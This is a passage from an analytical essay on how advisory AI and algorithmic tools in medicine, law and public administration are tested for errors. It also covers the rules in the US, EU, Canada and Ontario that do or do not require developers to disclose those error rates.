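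HTI-1, the rule Mintz describes, required developers of certified systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports 31 required items, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses outside the tool's intended scope among the items, and gives the deadline as 31 December 2024. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the system. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the items also covered the external validation process.

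This required developers to disclose information but not to measure error rates. They could mark some items as unavailable, including results on outside data. Even that was useful, because a hospital that read "not available" would know that nobody had given it an independent error rate.

The duty ends on 28 December 2026. On 28 October, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the information requirements for predictive tools and the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks. ONC dropped many other parts of the proposal after receiving more than 6,400 public comments, but it kept this change. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to leave the requirements as they were.

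When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Its evidence included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Developers had an interest in this finding because they bore the cost of the rule, but it's easy to believe, since a doctor with a full waiting room is unlikely to read about a model's training data.

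Some commenters replied that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. The information also served the staff who choose a hospital's software and monitor its safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that these staff could use it to compare what a vendor had promised with what the tool later did. How often clinicians open the page doesn't measure its value to these readers, who might need it once, before buying.

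ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But the FDA exempts many of these tools, reasoning that clinicians can review them, and recommends labels to make that review possible. ONC's rule was the main federal requirement to provide much of the same information. Without it, the FDA's exemption depends on labels that developers write voluntarily.

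Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, and large ones probably will. Commenters warned that providers would now have to vet tools themselves and might pay extra for features that used to be standard. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these features, and that separate charges would make the prices clearer. That may be true of software functions, but a small rural hospital has little power to make a large vendor share an unpublished validation study. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether the agency will propose new transparency requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

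### The case for the exemption and the case against it

Speed and access are the main arguments for the exemption. Medical guidelines change often, and developers would be slower to update software that applies them if they had to go through FDA review first. Small developers might not enter the market, and some clinics would go without useful reminders about drug interactions or overdue screening.

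Supporters can also point out that clinicians can lose their licences or be sued for malpractice, so they have strong reasons to check advice that seems odd. FDA review would not guarantee the evidence critics want about how well clinicians perform with the software. Many AI devices reach the market after their developers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often does not require a new trial in patients. Ending the exemption could therefore add delay without producing good evidence.

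However, clinicians often accept wrong advice, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make them notice an error that looks plausible. A patient who never received the right treatment may not know that software was involved, so many mistakes would never lead to a claim.

Voluntary disclosure also gives developers a reason not to test their software, since careful testing might reveal, say, a 20% error rate that would look bad on the label. Hospitals could correct this by refusing to buy untested software, but they would have to ask whether it had been tested.

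Hospitals can learn from records of their own reviews. Medicare's pilot programme WISeR uses AI to help decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not approved. The reviewers may have been too generous, so this doesn't prove the AI was wrong each time. Still, a gap that large is a good reason to test the AI. The public learned of the figures only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

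Speed and access are strong reasons not to make every developer wait for the FDA, but they are much weaker reasons to let developers withhold their validation results, since publishing them need not delay a product. These arguments also apply unevenly to the software that is now exempt. A reminder that a patient is due for a mammogram, with a link to the guideline, is easy to check and probably needs little testing. A model that ranks chemotherapy drugs from patterns in past cases is much harder to check, yet it can be exempt on the same terms.

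## How to test an advisory tool

A hospital or law firm can measure an advisory tool's error rate without a regulator by running the tool on past cases whose answers it knows. It can then compare its staff's decisions with and without the tool. Most of the difficulty comes from choices testers make beforehand, such as what the tool is for, who supplies the right answers and which cases to use.

### Fixing the intended use

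Testers should first write down who will use the tool, on which cases, and what the user will do with the output. The *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence)* checklist for studies of AI diagnostic tests includes a test's intended use and how it fits into the workflow. The purpose determines what counts as an error. For example, a sepsis alert that comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is not a success. Testers should also set the decision threshold in advance, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they will tend to pick one that happens to suit their sample.

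Testers also need to use the tool as its users will. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested two commercial tools that survey the laws of all 50 US states. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a language model writes an answer from what a database search finds.) Users of one tool, Lexis+ AI, can ask about every state at once or up to three at a time. When the researchers switched from the all-state mode to the three-state mode, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A firm that tested the three-state mode but used the all-state mode would be relying on the wrong error rate.

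### Where the right answers come from

The reference standard is the independent source of answers used to check the tool, such as a laboratory result, a later event or the judgment of experts who have not seen the tool's output. It can contain mistakes. Suppose the reference standard for a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 5% of the time. A perfect tool would appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and a tool that really was wrong 5% of the time would appear to be wrong 9.5% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to those in the standard. But if the tool had learned from the same experts who set the standard, it might share their mistakes and look better than it was.

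Afane and colleagues found surprisingly many mistakes in an official answer key. They tested tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using answers from a survey that takes US Department of Labor lawyers more than six months to compile. Besides the commercial tools, they tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to build. STARA answered "yes" to 181 questions where the key had "no". The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right on 135 of these. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

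Westlaw AI scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%, but against the uncorrected key, so those figures are not comparable with STARA's 92%. The researchers checked all three tools' apparent false alarms on only three questions. STARA was right in seven of nine, Lexis+ AI in three of eight and Westlaw AI in five of 47. A full correction would therefore raise the commercial tools' scores, though probably by less than STARA's. The researchers also concentrated on cases where STARA and the key disagreed, so a law that both had missed would still count as a correct "no". Testers can avoid both problems by rechecking every tool's disagreements with the key and a random sample of the agreements.

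When a tool is tested against expert opinion, the experts may disagree. Gitau notes that experienced haematologists can differ on whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, and that labelling by majority vote hides the disagreement. He recommends reporting how far the experts agreed, because a tool's accuracy on such labels measures its agreement with a particular group of people.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

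The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argued in 2022 that many decisions cannot be marked right or wrong. It accepts that a mole is either cancerous or not, but says there is no objectively correct list of people who deserve a job interview. If a bank rejects a loan application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, which is the selective-labels problem again. The firm also cites software that ranks one kidney patient ahead of another when their scores are 9.542 and 9.541, though the two are effectively equal.

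A single accuracy figure would mislead people about advisory tools, but testers can still count some kinds of error. A loan score is a prediction, so a bank can check how many of the borrowers it accepted at each score later defaulted. A tool that summarises job applications may misstate how long a candidate has worked, which anyone can check against the application.

Testers can also measure consistency by running the same application twice, or changing something that should not matter, such as the candidate's name, and counting how often the recommendation changes. If two kidney patients swap places when the software runs again, the order between them is noise. Inconsistent recommendations are a clear sign of a problem, though a consistent tool can still give bad ones.

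For the parts of the task that are matters of judgment, several experts can decide the same cases independently. Suppose half of applicants get interviews and two experienced recruiters agree on 70% of applications. A tool that agrees with each of them about 70% of the time is hard to call worse than a recruiter, while one that agrees 50% of the time does no better than a coin flip. If the recruiters agree with each other only half the time, there is no standard to test against, and a vendor has no basis for calling its product accurate.

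### Choosing the cases

The safest test sample is every case from a recent period in the place that will use the tool, or a random selection of them. Collins, Moons and colleagues write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) that test data should represent the people the model will be used on and exclude anyone whose data helped train it. The second condition is hard to verify for a language model, which may have learned from any public text. Testers can write new questions or use recent cases, and keep them private.

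Test sets can overstate a tool's accuracy in less obvious ways. If testers drop the cases on which experts disagreed, they remove many of the hardest ones. If they choose only very sick and very healthy patients, they leave out those a doctor would want advice about. Vals AI told each legal research product it tested which jurisdiction's law to search, because some of them have filters for this. It acknowledged that the test may therefore not have fully measured the products' ability to find the right sources.

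### How many cases

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make errors in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tool with no errors in 300 cases could plausibly have an error rate as high as 1%, and a tool with one error in 300 could have a rate as high as about 1.6%.

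Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. To support that rate by this rule, somebody would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations.

The table gives rough sizes for other tests. The last two rows assume that decisions are independent and that the test has the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In practice, decisions by the same reviewer resemble each other, so a test needs more decisions than these rows show, and many reviewers.

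| Purpose of the test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the error rate is probably below 1% | 300 with no errors |
| Measure an error rate of about 10% to within about 4 points | 200 |
| Measure sensitivity on 100 true cases when 2% of people have the condition | 5,000 |
| See how reviewers handle 100 mistakes by a tool that is wrong 5% of the time | 2,000 |
| Show that a tool cuts reviewers' error rate from 12% to 7.7% | 750 with the tool and 750 without |
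| Show that a tool cuts reviewers' error rate from 12% to 10% | 3,800 with the tool and 3,800 without |

Testing reviewers on 100 of the tool's mistakes is reasonable, because a smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the share they catch. If they catch 50, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. If a 400-case test yields only 20 mistakes and reviewers catch half, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

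### Scoring the tool alone

For yes-or-no advice, testers compare the output with the reference standard and report both false alarms and omissions. In the unemployment insurance test, the two commercial tools had similar accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the provisions, and 69% of its "yes" answers were right. The laws that Lexis+ AI missed, like other omissions, would be harder for a lawyer to notice than Westlaw AI's false alarms.

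Free-text answers take more judgment to score. A well-known example in law is the 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues, which had 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions to make the tools look bad. They graded each answer by hand for whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to reply or gave a correct answer without citing sources.

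| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The first and last products had the same hallucination rate, but one of them failed to give a complete answer to most questions. A vendor can lower its product's hallucination rate by making it refuse more often, so testers should report refusals as well.

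To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original grade on 41. That is respectable agreement for legal work, but a gap of a few points between two products could still come from inconsistent grading.

The vendors raised several objections. The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, instead of the company's main research product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this "by no means a fair comparison". The researchers had asked three times for access to the main product, and the company had refused. It gave them access after the first results came out, and the main product hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

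Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. Its procedure sounds careful, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements, but the company did not name the question types or publish its data. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since Westlaw's 42% would have been 67% if the researchers had counted every incomplete answer as accurate. Trick questions probably don't explain the gap, because the tools were most accurate on the ones with false premises and less accurate on questions closer to lawyers' ordinary work.

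In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis relied on the narrow definition of a hallucination described earlier and said it had not promised perfect answers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes the stricter test of checking whether the cited authority supports each important claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

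Newer tests use different tasks and scoring, so they can't show whether these products have improved. In the Vals test, which included neither company, the AI products were 78 to 81% accurate on the questions they answered.

The unit used to count errors matters as much for text as for sepsis alerts. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split answers about European privacy law into single factual claims. They tested eight research systems, not commercial products. In the best system, 1.5% of claims lacked support in the evidence, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one such claim. The average answer had about 18 claims, so it had many chances to include an unsupported one.

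Medical text shows the same effect. In a 2025 study by Asgari and co-authors, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found hallucinations in about 1.5% of them. Several of the researchers were from Tortus, a company that sells software for writing clinical notes. In the test of GPT-4's emergency summaries described earlier, 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per sentence and the second is per summary.

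### Scoring people with the tool and without it

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set out how to measure the errors of methods that depend on human judgment. Its report concerned forensic examiners, who compare evidence such as fingerprints and bullets. PCAST called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source only the researchers know. It said that experience, professional judgment and good laboratory practice cannot substitute for this evidence.

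PCAST also wanted courts to hear how high the error rate might plausibly be. In the fingerprint test by Ulery and colleagues, examiners made six wrong matches. Excluding inconclusive comparisons, PCAST calculated an error rate of one in 604, with a plausible upper limit of one in 306. For a second study, by Miami police, the upper limit was one in 18, although clerical slips may account for many of the mistakes.

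The same design suits advisory tools, because the final answer also depends on both a person and a technique. Testers can randomly assign cases to review with or without the tool and have every reviewer do some of each. Otherwise, one group may get the better reviewers or the easier cases. Some reviewers should also judge a few cases twice without the tool, to show how often answers change for no particular reason. The pathology experiment lacked this check. Reviewers should have their normal caseload. Testers can then get every number in the joint-error formula by comparing the reviewers' decisions with the reference standard.

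People who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual. PCAST favoured slipping test samples into ordinary casework, which the Houston Forensic Science Center has done for years. Airport X-ray software sometimes shows security staff fictional weapons and removes each image once they respond. A hospital or welfare office could plant known errors in a tool's advice in the same way, as long as somebody corrected them before any decision took effect.

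Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a similar approach for AI agents in drug development, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. A company would first rate the risk of each use as if it had no safeguards. Human review would then count as a safeguard, and the company would have to validate it as part of the workflow. The company therefore could not rate a use as low-risk just because a person signs off on the result.

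Testing how well reviewers catch errors can take fairly few cases. To support a claim that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, a company could plant 30 errors. If reviewers catch all 30, the rule of three puts the share they miss at no more than about 10%. If they miss one, the company would need to plant more errors to support the claim.

Most of the researchers behind VITAL work for companies that develop drugs, run clinical trials or supply AI computing, so they know the work but also have an interest in a standard their employers can meet. They based the framework on a review of 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, and applied it to four workflows. They acknowledge that others still need to check whether different assessors would reach the same ratings.

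### Groups, sites and new versions

A tool can have a low overall error rate and still do badly for one group, and detecting this in a small group takes a large test. If a group makes up 10% of a sample of 300, it has only 30 cases. Even if the tool makes no errors on those cases, its true error rate for the group could still be 10%. Testers can include extra people from small groups, then weight the results when they calculate the overall rate.

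Error rates can also vary with the type of question and the type of user. Two of the 40 question types in the unemployment insurance test accounted for 24 of STARA's 69 missed provisions. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from an official's or a citizen's. A tool that works well for lawyers may therefore do worse for people representing themselves.

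A good test result at one hospital may not hold at another, or for a new version of the tool. "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" makes this point, because validation only shows how a model did on particular data. Each site needs at least a small test on its own cases.

Testers can rerun a private set of known cases on each new version of a tool in an afternoon. Vendors sometimes object that their tools change too fast for anyone to study, which is true of randomised trials because they can take years. Testers should look for new mistakes as well as the total number, because new mistakes mean users have to relearn when to trust the tool. Newer versions are not always better. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of invented legal citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best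 version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

If an update leaves the tool's mistakes similar in number and kind, the earlier results for reviewers probably still hold. Otherwise, the testers should repeat at least a small version of the test with people. They need to know when the software has changed, so the buyer's contract should require the vendor to tell them.

### What researchers should report

Medical researchers have agreed on several checklists for reporting studies of AI tools:

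- TRIPOD+AI, from Collins and colleagues, covers models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, and has 27 items on how researchers built or tested the model and how well it performed.
- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe 18 new or modified items, including the datasets, how researchers evaluated the test, and bias.
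- DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use in real care, where Vasey (2022) wants researchers to evaluate performance, safety and the way people use the tool.
- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, ask for an account of how people and the software interact and an analysis of its errors.
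- TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) introduced, covers studies of large language models in healthcare.

None of these checklists sets a maximum error rate or requires a vendor to run a study. A paper could follow every item and report that a tool is wrong 40% of the time. A buyer can still use the checklists by comparing a vendor's study with the relevant one and asking about whatever is missing. Courts and law firms could borrow most of the items, since the intended use, the source of the answers and the version tested matter just as much for a legal tool.

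### Cheaper checks

A legal aid office or small clinic can't run a trial with thousands of cases, but a test on a few dozen can reveal a bad tool, even if it can't prove that a tool is good. Suppose a vendor claims 80% sensitivity, and a clinic runs the tool on the records of 30 past patients who had the condition. The tool should flag about 24 of them. If it flags 10, the clinic has a strong reason not to rely on the claim.

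Checking a random sample of 300 outputs would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. Ten offices that use the same version for similar work could each check 30 and pool the results. The sample should include cases the tool did not flag, so that the offices also find what it missed. A hospital can also run a new tool silently for a few weeks, as the Boston hospitals did with the sepsis model, and compare its output with what happened to the patients.

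None of these checks shows what people will do with the advice. Planting errors in it can show part of this. An organisation that is introducing a tool gradually can also choose at random which teams get it first and compare them with the teams still waiting. This adds almost no cost, but with a handful of teams it will detect only large effects.

A full trial is worth paying for when a tool will affect many people and cheaper checks don't answer the main question. In Kenya, for example, people might have concluded from better notes that AI Consult greatly benefited patients, and a randomised trial was needed to show that a large benefit was unlikely.

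## Who must disclose error rates, and to whom

A measured error rate is useful only to people who can see it. Doctors who use exempt medical software rely on labels that developers write voluntarily, and Wisconsin judges get a warning about COMPAS that gives no error rate. General laws on AI and automated decisions differ on whether anyone must measure a tool's errors, who receives the results, and whether a tool is exempt because a person makes the final decision.

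| Rule | Tools it covers | Does a human final decision take a tool out of scope? | What someone must measure | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems for listed high-risk uses | No | Accuracy, on metrics the developer picks | The organisation using the tool, and often the public |
| EU data protection law | Decisions based solely on automated processing | Not if the person draws strongly on the score | No error rate | The person affected can ask how the tool works |
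| Canada's federal directive | Tools that assist or replace an official's judgment | No | Bias and effectiveness | The public, in part |
| US federal agency policy | AI that is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | No | Expected performance in real use | The agency |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Tools that materially influence important decisions | Not if the tool materially influences them | No error rate | The person affected learns the tool's role |
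| California privacy rules, from 2027 | Tools that replace human decision-making, wholly or substantially | Yes, if the review is real | No error rate | The person affected can ask how the tool works |
| Ontario's proposals | AI output offered as evidence in a civil case | No | Validity and reliability | The judge and the other side |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing who qualifies for public benefits, triaging emergency patients, estimating whether someone will reoffend and helping judges research and apply the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that classification depends on the purpose the provider (the system's developer) intends for the system. Human involvement, such as a required check of the output, therefore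 "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use because they typically don't materially influence the decision. A system qualifies if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment.

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders could be exempt, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful". Software that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions could be exempt, but not if it recommends a result in the case. A system that profiles people, by evaluating things like their health, reliability or behaviour, is never exempt. PATTERN and COMPAS would therefore be high-risk in the EU, whoever made the final decision.

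The exemption for finished work is the most doubtful of the four. It could cover software that flags errors in an official's completed assessment, as long as the software doesn't offer a substantially different answer. Some cadets in the aircraft experiment switched to a wrong answer even though they had decided first. False flags could lead officials to do the same, and the developer would not have to declare how common false flags are.

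Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, although regulators can check their decisions. The law firm Freshfields notes that the degree of human involvement can still support an argument that a system has only a limited or preparatory function. The European Commission says its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

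Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe the circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups. These duties are much stronger than the FDA's labelling recommendations.

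But the Act doesn't specify which metrics to use. A provider could declare overall accuracy, even though a tool that never flags anybody can score well on it. Technical standards may eventually settle which metrics are required. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

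Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether overseers succeed. A provider could meet it with a training slide on automation bias and never learn how many of the tool's mistakes its users catch.

The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and some of those people can demand an explanation of its role, but neither duty requires deployers to disclose the error rate. However, the Act as passed in 2024 also requires providers to put the instructions in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. A rejected benefits applicant could look up the tool's declared accuracy there, but a suspect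 or an asylum seeker could not, because the Act keeps the instructions for police and migration systems out of the database.

None of these duties applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an older tool for years without receiving an accuracy figure.

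### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The word "solely" seems to exclude advisory tools, and a company could argue that any human signature puts its decisions outside the rule.

The Court of Justice rejected a version of that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The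 German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The judges were partly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank didn't know. SCHUFA knew but would have owed her no explanation.

How often a bank departs from a score can be a misleading measure of whether it draws strongly on that score. The bank might have refused most people with poor scores anyway, just as the Wisconsin judges mostly agreed with recommendations they never saw. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would show how much the score affects them.

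In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice decided that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. Someone with that explanation can spot a wrong address or someone else's debt, but the ruling doesn't give her the tool's error rate, so she still can't tell how many people with her score go on to pay their bills.

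### Rules for government agencies

Canada's Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess automated tools since 2019. It covers tools that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Departments give each tool an impact level from I to IV and publish the assessment. They must test for bias before launch, monitor the results, and publish information on how effective the tool is.

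At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The directive requires this review as well as testing, so it doesn't support the argument that human review can replace testing. Its weakness is that it doesn't define effectiveness as an error rate, so a department could report shorter waiting times and leave out how often the tool was wrong.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, setting rules for executive agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees it. Agencies must test the AI before use in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. If a vendor won't share the code, the agency can test the tool by giving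 it cases and observing the output.

That last provision removes a common excuse, because an agency can count errors on known cases without the vendor's secrets. However, the agency decides whether a score is a principal basis for a decision, and an official may honestly describe a score as one factor among many, as the judge in *Loomis* could. Senior officials can also grant waivers, and the memorandum doesn't cover the courts. The public can read an inventory of each agency's AI uses, but the memorandum doesn't generally require agencies to publish the error rates they find.

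### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or health care. A system that assisted a decision could count as a substantial factor if it was capable of altering the outcome. Organisations using such systems would have had to write impact assessments that included the metrics they used to evaluate performance.

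That law never took effect. In May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law begins on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" an important decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists predictions and recommendations among the outputs the law covers, so advisory tools are still in scope.

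The new law is weaker on measurement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from impact assessments to notices and rights for the people affected. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the person affected must get a description of the tool's role. They can then correct errors in their data and request human review. This helps when the data are wrong, but not when the data are right and the score comes from a bad model.

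California's privacy regulator has adopted the rules that come closest to exempting a tool because a human reviews its output. They cover technology that wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially assisted a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision in 2025. Businesses that already use covered tools have until January 2027 to comply.

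A person's sign-off counts as human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The argument that human review is enough assumes much the same conditions, but the rules require the business to meet them in practice. The first condition could indirectly require an error rate, since a flag is hard to interpret without knowing how many flags are false. But the rules don't require a business to test whether its reviewers notice errors, so it could easily convince itself that they do.

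California's rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover even tools that only facilitate a human decision. They don't require employers to test these tools for bias. But if someone sues, a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool, how well, and what it found, which gives employers a reason to test unless they expect bad results.

### Ontario's proposals on AI evidence

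Even though a judge or jury always makes the final decision in a civil trial, Ontario's proposals would still require proof that AI evidence is reliable. They resemble the stalled federal Rule 707, but they also cover AI output that an expert relies on.

The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025) reproduces the first version of the proposals, which would have required a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the software, describe the categories of training data and show that the results were "valid and reliable". The committee has since heavily amended the proposals. According to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026), the revised version allows a court to require this information, as well as the inputs and prompts. Disclosure that would have been automatic may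 now depend on a judge asking for it. If a party conceals that AI generated its evidence, the court will presume that the evidence is inadmissible.

The final wording is secret until the attorney general approves it. Meanwhile, Legal 500 reported on 18 November that Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, had advised judges to use the draft as a practical guide.

The Law Commission supported the original proposals but pointed out that there is no agreed meaning of "valid and reliable" for AI. A system could be valid in that it works as designed and still give discriminatory results, and it may perform very differently in use than in a laboratory. A requirement to state sensitivity, specificity and the population tested would remove much of that ambiguity. The Commission also warned that poorer litigants couldn't afford to challenge the other side's proof, and asked that judges take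 access to justice into account.

The Ontario Bar Association's *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that ordinary witnesses can't be expected to prove that software is reliable. It suggested that experts certify a program once and that vendors reuse the certificate, so that litigants would not need a new expert in every case. This could work well if each certificate stated the version, the type of case and the measured error rate, because a general certificate of reliability would not show how often the program errs.

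A certificate can't cover everything that affects a tool's answers, including how a question is worded. Lauwers gave Wilbur the example of asking an AI tool to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, and then asking the same tool to compare the employee's lack of productivity. The two questions would produce materially different answers. The revised rules won't force lawyers to reveal their prompts, which may show their strategy, but a judge can refuse the evidence if they don't.

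Since August 2026, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026) has required a lawyer's written argument to include a signed statement that every authority it cites is authentic, with a similar requirement for quotations. The lawyer must therefore check each output, instead of relying on the tool's error rate. That is reasonable for citations, which anyone can look up, although the Georgia divorce case shows that a signed statement doesn't prove that anyone checked them.

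### Three readers of an error rate

An organisation deciding whether to buy a tool can do the most with an error rate, because it can use it to compare products, choose a threshold, estimate how many false alarms its staff will have to handle, or decide not to buy. It needs the full results, including the joint error and the details of the test population, and staff opinion can't replace them. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* cites a Quebec pilot project in which 84% of the participating judges found AI compatible with their work and 89% wanted to keep using it. Those figures are encouraging for anyone introducing the tools, but they don't measure how often the tools were wrong.

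The person making the decision has less time and needs to know only how far to trust the tool's flag. The positive predictive value helps, but a list of the kinds of cases the tool handles badly is more useful. A caseworker who knows that a tool often misjudges self-employed people can check those files more closely.

A measured error rate can also help protect a decision-maker who overrides a tool. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and co-authors asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants tended to be harsher on the radiologist if AI software had flagged the abnormality, but were generally more lenient if they learned that half of the software's flags were false.

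The person affected usually can't use an error rate to show that the decision in their own case was wrong. If one in three flagged claims is overpaid, a particular flagged claim may still be one of those. But a lawyer can use the figure in an appeal to show that a flag alone is a poor reason to stop a payment. Journalists, auditors and advice charities can also compare the published rate with the outcomes of the many cases they see. The Dutch city's register of algorithms had no such figure.

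Vendors can fairly object that publishing an error rate makes them look worse than competitors that publish nothing, which is a good reason to require the same figures from everyone who sells tools for the same task. Some figures may also need a limited audience. If a benefits agency published exactly which fraudulent claims its software misses, it would help fraudsters avoid detection, so it could give that detail only to caseworkers and auditors.

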